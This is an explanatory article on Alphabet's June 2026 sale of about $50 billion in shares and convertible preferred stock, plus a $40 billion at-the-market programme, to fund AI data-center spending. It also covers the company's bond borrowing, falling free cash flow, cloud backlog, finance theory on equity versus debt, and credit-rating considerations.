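# Alphabet's $85 billion equity raise to fund AI spending, June 2026

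## What did Alphabet sell in June 2026?

Alphabet is the American company that owns Google, YouTube and the cloud-computing business Google Cloud. In the first week of June 2026, it sold about $50 billion of new shares and securities that will later turn into shares. It also set up a programme to sell up to $40 billion more over the following months. Alphabet said the money was for AI data centers and the chips and servers that fill them. In a presentation to investors that week, Alphabet (2026) forecast that it would spend $180–190 billion on such long-lived assets in 2026, about double the figure for 2025. The company had not sold new shares for cash for twenty years, since a few sales in its first years on the stock market.

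News reports on different days put the deal at $80 billion, $85 billion or $90 billion. Each total includes $40 billion of shares that Alphabet had permission to sell but had not yet sold.

### Shares, debt and free cash flow

A company that needs more cash than its business brings in can borrow the money or sell part of itself. If it borrows, from a bank or by issuing bonds, it has to pay interest and repay the debt on a set date, however the business is doing. The lenders get nothing extra if the company does well. In an equity raise, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors for cash it never has to pay back. The investors become part-owners, so they gain if profits and the share price rise, but if the company fails, they get only whatever is left after the lenders are repaid.

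When a company sells new shares, each existing share represents a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. If a company with 100 shares sells 10 new ones, someone with one share goes from owning 1% of the company to about 0.9%. This doesn't necessarily make that shareholder poorer, because the company now also has the cash from the sale. The effect depends largely on the price the new shareholders paid and what the company does with the money.

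Alphabet lists two classes of ordinary shares on Nasdaq. Class A (ticker GOOGL) carries one vote per share and Class C (GOOG) carries none, but both have the same right to dividends. Alphabet split the June sale evenly between them.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, which for Alphabet are mostly servers, chips and data centers. Accountants subtract the cost of an asset from profit gradually over the years the company uses it, rather than all at once, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. A company that is building heavily can therefore report a large profit while its cash falls.

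In July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the sale, Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow (the cash that the business brings in from its operations). Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports operating cash flow of $42.3 billion and capex of $51.4 billion. Free cash flow, which is the first figure minus the second, was therefore minus $9.1 billion. Profit for the same three months was $26.2 billion. Much of the gap between profit and free cash flow arises because capex is deducted from profit gradually, as depreciation. Depreciation of property and equipment reduced profit by only $8.4 billion that quarter, about a sixth of what Alphabet spent on new property and equipment.

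When free cash flow is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall from savings, borrowing or new shares. Money from those sources does not count towards free cash flow, so selling stock can add cash without improving the measure. For example, Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, shows that operations brought in $84.9 billion between January and June and capex took $80.6 billion, leaving free cash flow of $4.3 billion. Over the same six months, Alphabet received $49.6 billion from selling shares and preferred stock and $56.2 billion from new debt.

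### From $80 billion to $90 billion

On Monday, June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to raise $80 billion in four parts.

As part of the raise, Alphabet sold $15 billion of ordinary Class A and Class C shares through an underwritten offering, in which banks buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led the offering.

Alphabet planned to raise another $15 billion through the same banks by selling mandatory convertible preferred stock. This stock pays a fixed dividend for about three years and must then convert into ordinary shares, in this case around May 15, 2029. Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000, so Alphabet offered depositary shares, each representing one twentieth of a preferred share and priced at $50.

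Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate Warren Buffett built, agreed to buy $10 billion of ordinary shares directly from Alphabet. This was a private placement, a sale negotiated between the two companies and not open to the public.

The remaining $40 billion was an at-the-market (ATM) programme, which allows Alphabet to sell new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the market price at the time. Alphabet did not expect to start selling before the third quarter.

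The total changed twice within the week. Investors ordered more of the underwritten securities than Alphabet had offered, so the company sold more. When Alphabet (2026) announced the prices on June 2, it had increased the offering of ordinary shares from $15 billion to $18 billion and that of preferred stock from $15 billion to $16.75 billion. The Berkshire placement and the ATM programme did not change, so the total rose by $4.75 billion to $84.75 billion.

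The second increase came from the underwriting banks. A company usually grants its underwriters an over-allotment option, which lets them buy extra securities at the offering price for a limited time. Banks commonly sell investors somewhat more than the basic size of the deal. They use the option to deliver the extra securities if the price doesn't fall, and can buy them for less in the market if it does. Alphabet gave its underwriters 30 days to use the option on the ordinary shares and 13 days for the depositary shares. Each option covered about 15% of the basic amount.

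The banks quickly used both options in full. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, a notice from the underwriters' law firm, lists about 7.6 million additional ordinary shares and 50 million additional depositary shares. At the offering prices, the ordinary shares were worth $2.7 billion and the depositary shares $2.5 billion. That $5.2 billion brought the total from $84.75 billion to $89.95 billion, which is commonly rounded to $90 billion.

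| Part of the raise ($ billion) | Announced June 1 | Priced June 2 | With the banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Class A and C shares | 15 | 18 | 20.7 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 15 | 16.75 | 19.25 |
| Berkshire Hathaway placement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *Sold in June* | *40* | *44.75* | *49.95* |
| ATM programme (upper limit) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **80** | **84.75** | **89.95** |

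Pricing sets the terms, but money and securities change hands only at the closing, a few days later. The ordinary share sale and the Berkshire placement closed on June 4, and Alphabet issued the preferred stock the next day.

The totals in headlines differ because they describe different stages of the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026), published on the morning of June 2, used the figure from the announcement. Reports of $84.75 billion, or "about $85 billion", use the size at pricing, which Alphabet rounded to $85 billion in its investor presentation. The $90 billion figure includes the banks' options and appears in notices from law firms that worked on the deal. One of these notices, Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), gives all three totals.

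Smaller figures also circulate, and $40 billion is especially easy to misread. "Alphabet's $40 billion share sale" could refer to the limit on the ATM programme, the two underwritten offerings after the banks used their options ($39.95 billion), or the size planned on June 1 for everything except the ATM programme.

### Fifty billion sold, forty billion permitted

By the evening of June 5, Alphabet had sold $49.95 billion of securities. It later reported that, after the banks' fees and other expenses, it received $20.5 billion for the ordinary shares, $19.0 billion for the preferred stock and $10.0 billion from Berkshire, for a total of $49.5 billion in cash. It immediately spent about $1.0 billion of this on capped calls, which are options bought to offset some of the dilution from the preferred stock.

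The June proceeds were large even for Alphabet, but they would pay for slightly less than three months of its capital spending at the third-quarter rate of $51.4 billion.

The other $40 billion is the most Alphabet can raise under an agreement it signed with the three lead banks on June 1. The agreement allows it to sell shares through them in amounts and at times it chooses. No investor had promised to buy those shares, and their number could not be known in advance because it depends on the share price on each day of selling. In its quarterly report, Alphabet stated that it was "not obligated to sell any" and that it had sold none under the programme as of June 30.

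Alphabet's June 2 press release has "$84.75 Billion Equity Capital Raise" in its title, but according to the text, that sum includes "potential gross proceeds" from the ATM programme. Alphabet planned to use the programme mainly to help meet tax bills on the shares it gives employees, whereas it earmarked the money from the June sales for general corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure.

Alphabet raised about $50 billion in June. Larger totals, which add the two amounts together, overstate this by $40 billion, but they are a reasonable measure of how much new stock the company was prepared to issue.

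Rijo reports that Alphabet sold a further $12.4 billion of new shares between July and September. It presumably sold them through the ATM programme, which it had planned to open in that quarter. If so, it had sold about $62 billion of securities by the end of September, including the June sales, and had permission to sell roughly $28 billion more.

### The previous sale, in 2006

Alphabet appears to have last sold shares to raise money in the spring of 2006, when it was still called Google and had been on the stock market for less than two years.

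Google announced its 2006 stock sale on March 29 and priced it two days later. It sold 5.3 million Class A shares at $389 each, for $2.066 billion, according to *More on the Google Offering* (Sjostrom, 2006). Goldman Sachs was the only underwriter and charged a flat $1 million, less than 0.05% of the proceeds. Sjostrom wondered how Google had secured such a low fee. The cash flow statement in Google's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2006) shows net proceeds of $2.06 billion.

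In 2006, Google was about to join the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and funds that track the index would have to buy its shares. The company said it was selling stock partly to meet that demand, as *Google's latest stock sale raises concerns* (2006) reported. A shortage of cash had little to do with the sale. Google's free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2006, when its operations brought in $1.67 billion and its capital expenditure was $1.04 billion.

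The company's last share sale before 2026 was in 2006, about six months after a sale twice as large in September 2005. Reuters put the 2005 sale at $4.18 billion, at $295 a share.

Since 2006, Alphabet has continued to issue shares to employees as pay every year. It has also raised some money by selling stakes in its subsidiaries, including $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither involves selling new Alphabet shares to investors for cash. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025, but bought back none in the first half of 2026.

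The $50 billion sale in June 2026 was about 24 times the size of Google's 2006 sale, which raised $2.06 billion. But it was smaller relative to the company, equalling about 8% of Alphabet's total assets at the end of the previous year, compared with about 20% for the 2006 sale.

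## How was Alphabet paying for its AI build-out before the sale?

Until June 2026, Alphabet paid for its data centers with cash from its business and, increasingly, with borrowed money. Most of the cash came from advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned $40.6 billion in operating profit, and Google Cloud earned $6.6 billion. Alphabet's operating cash flow that quarter was 27% higher than a year earlier, but its capital spending had more than doubled.

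### Capex and the cash to pay for it

Alphabet's capex rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025, according to cash flow figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semianalysis CEO* (2026). In February 2026 Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion for the year. On April 29 it raised the range to $180–190 billion to include spending connected with Intersect, an energy developer it had bought in March. The middle of that range is about six times the 2022 figure. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, told analysts that capex would "significantly increase" again in 2027 but gave no number, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The 2026 forecast was unchanged when Alphabet sold the shares. In July Alphabet raised the top of the range to $205 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

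About 60% of the infrastructure spending in the first quarter went to servers, and the rest to data centers and networking equipment. Alphabet has to pay for much of this long before it can use it. At the end of March it owned $108.6 billion of assets that were not yet in service, mostly unfinished data centers and equipment, up from $78.6 billion three months earlier. It also owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The capex figures exclude these bills until Alphabet pays them.

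Over the twelve months to March 2026, Alphabet generated $174.4 billion in operating cash flow and spent $110.0 billion on capex, which left $64.4 billion of free cash flow. If operating cash flow stayed the same in 2026 while capex rose to $185 billion, Alphabet would be $10.6 billion short before paying for anything else. That is probably too pessimistic, because operating cash flow was growing. If it grew all year at the first quarter's 27%, it would reach about $209 billion and leave $24 billion after capex.

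Alphabet also had other things to pay for. The table gives a rough sum for 2026, based on what the company had spent or promised by the end of March.

| 2026, $ billion | If operating cash flow stayed level | If it grew by 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 174.4 | 208.6 |
| Capex (middle of the forecast) | −185.0 | −185.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−10.6** | **23.6** |
| Acquisitions paid for by March | −33.6 | −33.6 |
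| Payments for employee share awards | −21.9 | −21.9 |
| Dividends | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Investment in a private company | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| **Shortfall before any buybacks** | **−86.6** | **−52.4** |

The acquisitions were mainly Wiz, a cloud security company that cost $29.5 billion, and Intersect, which cost $5.9 billion. The payments for share awards are mostly taxes. When employees receive shares as pay, Alphabet keeps some of the shares and pays the tax on them in cash. These payments came to $5.5 billion in the first quarter, and the table is based on the same rate continuing for the rest of the year.

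The last item is part of a $40 billion commitment that Alphabet made in March to a company it did not name. Alphabet expected to pay $10 billion in the second quarter, and the other $30 billion depends on the company meeting certain targets by 2030. The amount matches The Standard's May report of an investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models.

Alphabet had already raised about $51 billion from bonds by the end of May, close to the smaller of the two shortfalls. If its cash flow kept growing and it bought back no shares, it could therefore get through 2026 without spending much of its savings. But that would leave nothing extra for 2027, when capex was due to rise again.

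At the end of March, Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly, almost exactly what it had at the end of December. It kept that balance steady by borrowing $29.9 billion during the quarter, net of repayments, which was nearly enough to cover the acquisitions. Its cash and securities exceeded its debt by about $46 billion at the end of March, down from about $78 billion at the end of December. Alphabet borrowed about $20 billion more in May, which brought its debt to just over $100 billion. The May borrowing did not change the gap because it added equally to cash and debt.

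Alphabet's free cash flow in the first quarter was $10.1 billion, much less than its profit of $62.6 billion. The profit included $36.9 billion of gains on shares in other companies, mostly from increases in the estimated value of private companies. Alphabet had not sold the stakes, so the gains brought in no cash to spend on servers.

Alphabet would also have found it hard to cut the spending quickly. At the end of March it had $332.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, mainly for infrastructure, and $138.0 billion of that was short-term. It had also signed leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun and would cost $75.6 billion over their terms. These sums are separate from the $100 billion of debt.

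Still, Alphabet stated in the same quarterly report that its savings, operations and financing would cover its needs for at least the next 12 months. That financing included money it had yet to raise.

### What the spending was for

Alphabet said it was spending so much because it could not meet demand for computing power. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told analysts in April that the company was "compute constrained" and that Cloud revenue would have been higher with more capacity. Even so, Cloud revenue rose 63% from a year earlier to $20.0 billion in the first quarter, and the division's operating profit tripled.

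Alphabet needs the new data centers to serve Cloud customers, train its Gemini models, and run AI features in Search and its other products. Pichai said the company starts with the needs of Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, when it divides up capacity. When an analyst asked on the Alphabet call how much went to Cloud customers and how much to internal use, Pichai gave no figures. It is therefore hard to say how much of the $180–190 billion depended on Cloud growth.

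The most concrete evidence of demand was Google Cloud's backlog, the value of what customers have contracted to buy but the company has not yet delivered. It stood at $462 billion at the end of March, excluding contracts that customers can cancel. Alphabet counts the money as revenue only as it provides the services or ships the equipment, so a large backlog does little to pay for construction today.

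Alphabet expected just over half of the backlog, or a little over $230 billion, to become revenue within 24 months. That would average about $115 billion a year, compared with Cloud's annualized first-quarter revenue of about $80 billion. The timing depends partly on how quickly customers use what they have ordered and partly on whether Alphabet can deliver it. Alphabet needed the new data centers to turn these contracts into revenue.

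The backlog had grown from $106 billion in mid-2025 (CRN's *Google Cloud CEO On $106B Backlog, Gemini AI ‘Large-Scale Adoption’*) to $240 billion at the end of that year (Kantrowitz and Swant, 2026). It then nearly doubled in three months. A small part of that jump, about $7.3 billion, came from contracts lasting a year or less, which Alphabet had not counted before. The total also included sales of TPUs, Google's AI chips, to customers who would run them in their own data centers. Alphabet expected most of the revenue from those sales in 2027.

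Anthropic appears to account for much of the increase. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, and that this suggested Anthropic made up more than 40% of the backlog. The Information's source was one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, and Alphabet did not break down the backlog by customer.

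It is also unclear whether the backlog included Anthropic's agreement for Google's chips, because Alphabet measured the backlog on March 31 and The Standard dated the agreement to April. But the backlog rose by about $222 billion in the quarter, which is hard to explain without a contract of roughly $200 billion. If the whole $200 billion was in the March figure, the backlog from all other customers grew by only about $22 billion.

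This concentration was common among the large cloud companies. The Decoder, citing the same article in The Information, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, together accounted for about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Both AI companies were losing money and relied on investors to pay for much of their computing.

Alphabet was itself one of Anthropic's investors, so some of the cash it put into the company could come back as Cloud revenue. Alphabet had also signed "backstop" agreements for other companies' data centers in connection with some of its chip sales. Under these agreements, it must cover certain payments if another party defaults, although it can then take over the data center lease or sublet it. Alphabet had up to $28.4 billion at risk through these agreements at the end of March, and it added about $15.3 billion in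 April.

If a large AI company failed to pay, Alphabet could therefore lose expected revenue and part of its investment while also bearing the cost of a backstop. It could probably rent the computing power to someone else while demand exceeded supply, but that would be much harder if the whole AI industry slowed down. The backlog has kept growing since the sale, reaching $561 billion by the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

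### Borrowing in six currencies

Alphabet had little debt until 2025. Of the roughly $100 billion it owed on June 1, 2026, only $11 billion came from bonds sold before 2025. It began to borrow more heavily in the spring of 2025, when it sold about $5 billion of dollar bonds. It also sold its first euro bonds that spring, worth €6.75 billion according to Particle.news' *Alphabet Prices Six-Tranche Euro Bonds, Raising At Least €3 Billion*. The larger sales began that November.

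| Sale | Amount | In US dollars | Orders from investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, dollars | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion | about $90 billion |
| November 2025, euros | €6.5 billion | $7.7 billion | – |
| February 2026, dollars | $20 billion | $20 billion | $103 billion at the peak |
| February 2026, sterling | £5.5 billion | $7.5 billion | nearly £30 billion |
| February 2026, Swiss francs | CHF 3.1 billion | about $4 billion | – |
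| May 2026, euros | €9 billion | $10.5 billion | more than €18.3 billion |
| May 2026, Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | $6.2 billion | nearly C$20 billion |
| May 2026, yen | ¥576.5 billion | $3.6 billion | – |

The order book, which is the total of investors' orders, indicates demand but tends to exaggerate it. Investors often order more bonds than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. Some also withdraw when the banks lower the interest rate on offer.

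In the November dollar sale, Alphabet offered bonds lasting from three to 50 years. The banks first suggested that the 50-year bonds would yield about 1.35 percentage points more than US government bonds. This extra yield over a government bond of similar maturity is called the credit spread. Investors placed $90 billion of orders, which let the banks cut the spread to 1.07 points, Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. Alphabet sold the euro bonds at the same time, and its two euro sales made it the largest corporate borrower in that market in 2025.

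On February 9, 2026, less than a week after forecasting capital spending of up to $185 billion, Alphabet returned to the dollar bond market and borrowed $20 billion instead of the $15 billion it had planned. Its spreads ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 percentage points, according to *Hey Google, how much can I borrow* (2026), a review by the investment firm Mawer. Oracle, which has a lower credit rating, had paid spreads of 0.95 to 1.95 points on its fixed-rate bonds a week earlier.

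The next day Alphabet sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs for the first time. Each was the largest corporate bond sale ever in its market, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI*. The sterling sale was nearly twice the size of the previous record, a £3 billion sale by the utility National Grid in 2016.

Alphabet's borrowing included £1 billion of bonds that pay 6.125% a year and that it does not have to repay until 2126. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997. Governments and universities sell most of them, because few investors can be confident that a company will survive for a century. But British pension funds and insurers need investments that match payments they will owe decades from now. Investors ordered about £9.5 billion of Alphabet's century bond, according to Particle.news' *Alphabet’s 100-Year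 Sterling Bond Draws Outsize Demand*.

Alex Ralph, a bond fund manager quoted by Bloomberg, could not justify buying a 100-year bond from most companies and noted that such bonds tend to be issued at market peaks. Alphabet's $1.4 billion century bond got a lot of attention, although it supplied less than 5% of what the company borrowed that week.

Demand in February was strong enough that investors accepted fewer protections than usual. Most bonds from highly rated companies include a clause that protects bondholders if the company changes hands. Alphabet's bonds had no such clause, as Reuters pointed out in *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026). Recent bonds from Oracle and Meta also lacked one.

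In May Alphabet borrowed only outside the United States. It sold euro bonds and its first Canadian dollar bonds on the same day, and the Canadian sale was the largest by any company in that currency. About a week later it sold yen bonds. Reuters reported that this was the largest yen bond sale ever by a foreign company, breaking a record held by Berkshire Hathaway. Berkshire soon became the largest single buyer in Alphabet's share sale.

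Alphabet paid slightly more to borrow in euros in May than in November. The spreads were wider at the same maturities, according to Treasury & Risk, and Alphabet offered an average of 8.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of extra yield to attract buyers, up from 7.8. A May bond due in 2034 pays 3.625% a year, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). A November bond due in the same year pays 3.125%. Part of that difference may reflect a general rise in interest rates. Investors ordered about twice as many euro bonds as Alphabet sold, compared with about five times as many dollar bonds in February. This is weak evidence that demand was fading, because the euro and dollar bond markets are different.

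Alphabet sold bonds abroad mainly because so many technology companies were borrowing in dollars. The five hyperscalers sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. In February, Morgan Stanley expected their total borrowing to reach $400 billion in 2026. Investors may demand higher yields to buy more bonds from the same group of companies. Karl Schamotta, a strategist at the payments company Corpay, told Treasury & Risk that the dollar market was "becoming crowded" and that foreign investors wanted exposure to American AI. By selling in several currencies, Alphabet could reach these investors without putting too many bonds into any one market. Mawer credited this approach with limiting the pressure on spreads.

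Foreign-currency debt also suits Alphabet because it makes about half its sales outside the United States. If the euro falls, Alphabet's European business is worth less in dollars, but so are its euro debts. At the end of March, Alphabet was using $19.6 billion of foreign-currency debt to offset this risk.

Alphabet probably borrowed about $52 billion, the total of its six debt sales in February and May. That agrees with the company's own figures of $31.1 billion after costs in the first quarter and about $20 billion afterwards. Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) put the total higher, at close to $60 billion, and Mawer gave a similar figure for the four months from February.

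Alphabet could easily afford this debt. Its operations generated $100 billion of cash in about seven months. In the first quarter it incurred about $0.8 billion of interest, including interest added to the cost of unfinished assets, and earned $1.4 billion on its savings. It could also borrow up to $25 billion for short periods through a commercial paper programme, under which it owed nothing at the end of March. S&P rated the May euro and Canadian bonds AA+, one step below its highest rating.

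### Free cash flow forecasts before the sale

Analysts had been predicting for months that capex would use up most of Alphabet's cash flow, but they disagreed about how much would be left. Free cash flow was $73 billion in 2025. In March, *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) said it might fall to roughly $8 billion in 2026. A month or two later, analysts cited by the Financial Times expected it to stay positive but reach its lowest level in more than a decade, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*. At the start of June, the average forecast was about $20 billion, according to FactSet data in *Alphabet just stepped up the AI spending race*. With capex of $185 billion, free cash flow of $20 billion would require about $205 billion of operating cash flow, close to the more optimistic column in the table above.

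Forecasts for 2027 were lower still. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in April that Alphabet's free cash flow would be "basically zero" that year. Patel thought Google had an excellent record of investing its money, and he took its willingness to spend everything it earned as a sign of confidence in AI.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar date by extending past trends. Across the hyperscalers, operating cash flow had been growing by about 23% a year since 2023 and capex by about 70%. On its own trend, Alphabet's capex would overtake its operating cash flow around the first quarter of 2027. Capex overtook cash flow about three quarters earlier than that. Alphabet reported in July that its free cash flow had been negative in April to June 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004.

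## Why did Alphabet sell shares instead of borrowing more?

Alphabet could have borrowed the $50 billion. Its credit rating was very high, it had sold about $20 billion of bonds the month before, and its savings still exceeded its debts. Companies in that position rarely sell shares, because lenders accept a low fixed return from them while shareholders expect more. The announcement surprised the market, according to Axios' *Here comes the stock deluge* (2026). Alphabet explained its choice only in general terms, so most specific explanations come from analysts and journalists.

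### What finance theory predicts

In 1984 the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf published an explanation of why companies avoid selling shares, based on the fact that managers know more about their company than investors do.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its managers know whether the business is worth $12,000 or $8,000. Investors can't tell and consider both values equally likely, so the shares trade at $100 each. The company needs $2,000 for a project that will be worth $2,200, and it can raise the money by selling 20 new shares at $100 each.

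If the business is really worth $12,000, it will be worth $14,200 with the project, or $118.33 for each of the 120 shares. The existing shares would have been worth $120 each without the project, so their owners lose $1.67 a share, even though the project is profitable, because the new shareholders paid too little. If the business is worth only $8,000, the total becomes $10,200, or $85 a share, and the existing shareholders gain $5 a share.

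Managers who want to help existing shareholders will therefore sell only in the second case. Investors can work this out too, so when the company announces a sale, they conclude that the business is worth $8,000. The share price falls to about $82, which reflects the true value of the business plus the gain from the project. Borrowing avoids most of this problem. If the lenders are certain to be repaid, they don't need to know which value is right, and the existing shareholders keep the whole $200 gain (ignoring interest).

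This reasoning leads to the "pecking order", in which companies spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. The hyperscalers as a group roughly followed this order. According to Semafor (2026), they paid for data centers with cash from their businesses in 2024, turned to bonds and off-balance-sheet deals by the middle of 2025, and then began selling stock. But Alphabet sold shares when it could still have borrowed much more.

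In the other standard account, the trade-off theory, a company weighs the tax advantage of debt against its risks. Interest reduces taxable profit, while dividends do not. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, every $100 of interest saves $21 in tax. But a company with too much debt may fail to make its payments, and even before that may lose customers or have to cancel good investments. On this account, a company should borrow until the tax saved on another dollar of debt no longer outweighs the added risk.

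By this standard Alphabet had very little debt. It owed $100 billion, just over 2% of its roughly $4.3 trillion market value. Borrowing another $50 billion at 5% would have saved about $525 million a year in tax and barely changed the chance of default. Both theories therefore predict that Alphabet would have borrowed.

### Comparing the cost of bonds and shares

Stephen Ju, an analyst at the bank UBS, counted the cost of raising equity rather than debt among the sale's drawbacks, according to *Alphabet just stepped up the AI spending race*. The usual view is that shares cost a company more than bonds, though how much more depends heavily on how one measures the cost of shares.

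The cost of debt is easier to estimate. Alphabet's Canadian dollar bonds from May pay from 3.65% for five years to 5% for 30 years, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Their average, weighted by bond size, is 4.35%, or about 3.4% after the tax saving. US dollar bonds might have cost somewhat more, so the table also includes a bond at 5%.

One common measure of what it costs a company to sell shares is the earnings yield, a year's profit per share divided by the share price. Alphabet earned $5.11 a share in the first quarter, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026). At that rate, a year's profit would be 5.8% of the $355.20 that investors paid for each Class A share, a price listed in Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). But nearly half of the first-quarter profit, after tax, came from gains on stakes in other companies, and those gains may not recur. Without them, the yield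 would be about 3.1%.

| Measure | Annual rate | On $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar bonds from May 2026, after tax | 3.4% | $1.7 billion |
| A bond at 5%, after tax | 4.0% | $2.0 billion |
| Earnings yield, all first-quarter profit | 5.8% | $2.9 billion |
| Earnings yield, without investment gains | 3.1% | $1.5 billion |
| Return that shareholders might require | 8–10% | $4–5 billion |

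The adjusted earnings yield, which makes shares look slightly cheaper than bonds, is misleading because it counts only current profit. Bondholders receive fixed interest, but shareholders have a claim on all of the company's future profit, and buyers paid $355 a share because they expected that profit to grow.

A better measure is the return investors require for holding the shares. Nobody can observe it directly, but a reasonable guess is 8–10% a year, three to five percentage points more than Alphabet's 30-year bonds pay. The extra return compensates investors for the risk that the shares fall. By this measure, shares cost more than twice as much as debt.

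The lower interest rate on debt doesn't make borrowing the better choice. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, without taxes and other complications, a company cannot make itself more valuable by replacing shares with debt. Lenders get paid first, so each additional dollar of debt makes the shares riskier and raises the return that shareholders require. Suppose Alphabet's shareholders require 9% and it borrows $50 billion at 5%, a difference of $2 billion a year. That saving would disappear if the required return on the existing $4.3 trillion of shares rose by even 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to detect.

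The remaining differences between selling shares and borrowing come from complications that Modigliani and Miller left out. One is the tax saving, which favors debt by about half a billion dollars a year. The price of the shares can matter much more. In *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts*, the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that a share was worth $433. If that was right, Alphabet sold 87 million ordinary shares to the public and Berkshire for about $7 billion less than they were worth. If the shares were instead worth 10% less than the sale price, existing shareholders gained about $3 billion.

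Selling shares also requires much less cash than borrowing in the short run. At Alphabet's current dividend, $50 billion of ordinary shares would receive about $120 million a year, while a 5% bond of the same size would require $2.5 billion in interest. The actual sale saved less cash because the preferred stock pays 6.25%, or about $1.2 billion a year, until it converts in 2029. Alphabet's total payments are still about half of what it would have paid in interest, before tax, and it never has to repay the $50 billion.

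### Alphabet's own explanation

Alphabet's executives emphasized the strength of the company's balance sheet and did not argue that selling shares was cheaper than borrowing. In Alphabet's June presentation, Sundar Pichai said the company would pay for its investments "in a balanced way", using operating cash flow, debt and the share sale. Anat Ashkenazi said Alphabet aimed to keep "one of the strongest balance sheets in the world", with plenty of cash, several sources of funding and "prudent leverage". She called the sale a "proactive move to optimize our financial flexibility".

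These are real advantages. A company with little debt can borrow quickly if its spending rises or its profits fall, even when investors may not want its shares. But the executives did not give a debt limit, a target credit rating or an estimate of what the flexibility was worth, so "balanced" could describe a sale of $10 billion or $50 billion.

In December 2025, Bank of America's analysts thought the hyperscalers were selling bonds for balance-sheet flexibility and a lower cost of capital, and said the companies generated enough cash to borrow much more (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, Alphabet gave flexibility as a reason to sell shares. The two explanations are consistent if Alphabet expected in June to need far more money than it had expected to need in December, but it did not say so directly.

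### Protecting the credit rating

S&P rates Alphabet AA+, the second-highest rating on its scale. Moody's rates it Aa2, the third-highest on an equivalent scale. A large increase in debt could lower these ratings and make future borrowing more expensive.

S&P Global Ratings looks mainly at net debt, which is debt minus cash, compared with EBITDA, a measure of annual profit before interest, tax and depreciation. It might downgrade Alphabet if net debt exceeded one year of EBITDA. S&P estimated in *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (2025) that Alphabet would have to add more than $200 billion of net debt to reach that level. The Information put the room to borrow at close to $200 billion.

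A rough calculation also indicates that the rating was in no immediate danger. Fintool's figures imply EBITDA of about $149 billion in 2025. At the end of March 2026 Alphabet's cash exceeded its debt by $46 billion, so it could have added about $195 billion of net debt before reaching the threshold. Borrowing and spending $50 billion would have used about a quarter of that. Before the sale, an S&P report placed Alphabet and Microsoft ahead of the other hyperscalers in their capacity to take on debt (The DESK, *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, 2026).

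The position looks less comfortable over two years. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Alphabet's capex could reach $300 billion in 2027, according to the investment newsletter Altimetry. If Alphabet spent that much and neither sold nor bought back shares, its net debt at the end of 2027 would depend mostly on how fast its business grew. Net debt would be about $40 billion if operating cash flow grew by 27% a year, as in the first quarter of 2026, but about $165 billion, above S&P's threshold, if operating cash flow stayed level.

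These figures leave out Alphabet's future leases and backstop agreements, which together totaled about $119 billion. S&P counts some such obligations as debt, judging each guarantee separately. Moody's warned in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that accounting rules do not capture the whole exposure. If S&P counted the full $119 billion, which is unlikely, it would use up more than half of Alphabet's $195 billion of room.

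Oracle's case shows that selling shares can help a company's credit rating. When S&P downgraded Oracle, it forecast that debt would fall to about 4.5 times EBITDA, rather than the 4.8 times it had forecast earlier. S&P attributed part of the improvement to $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock and a planned $20 billion share sale, PPC Land reported. But Oracle was close to losing its investment-grade rating, and Alphabet was nowhere near that.

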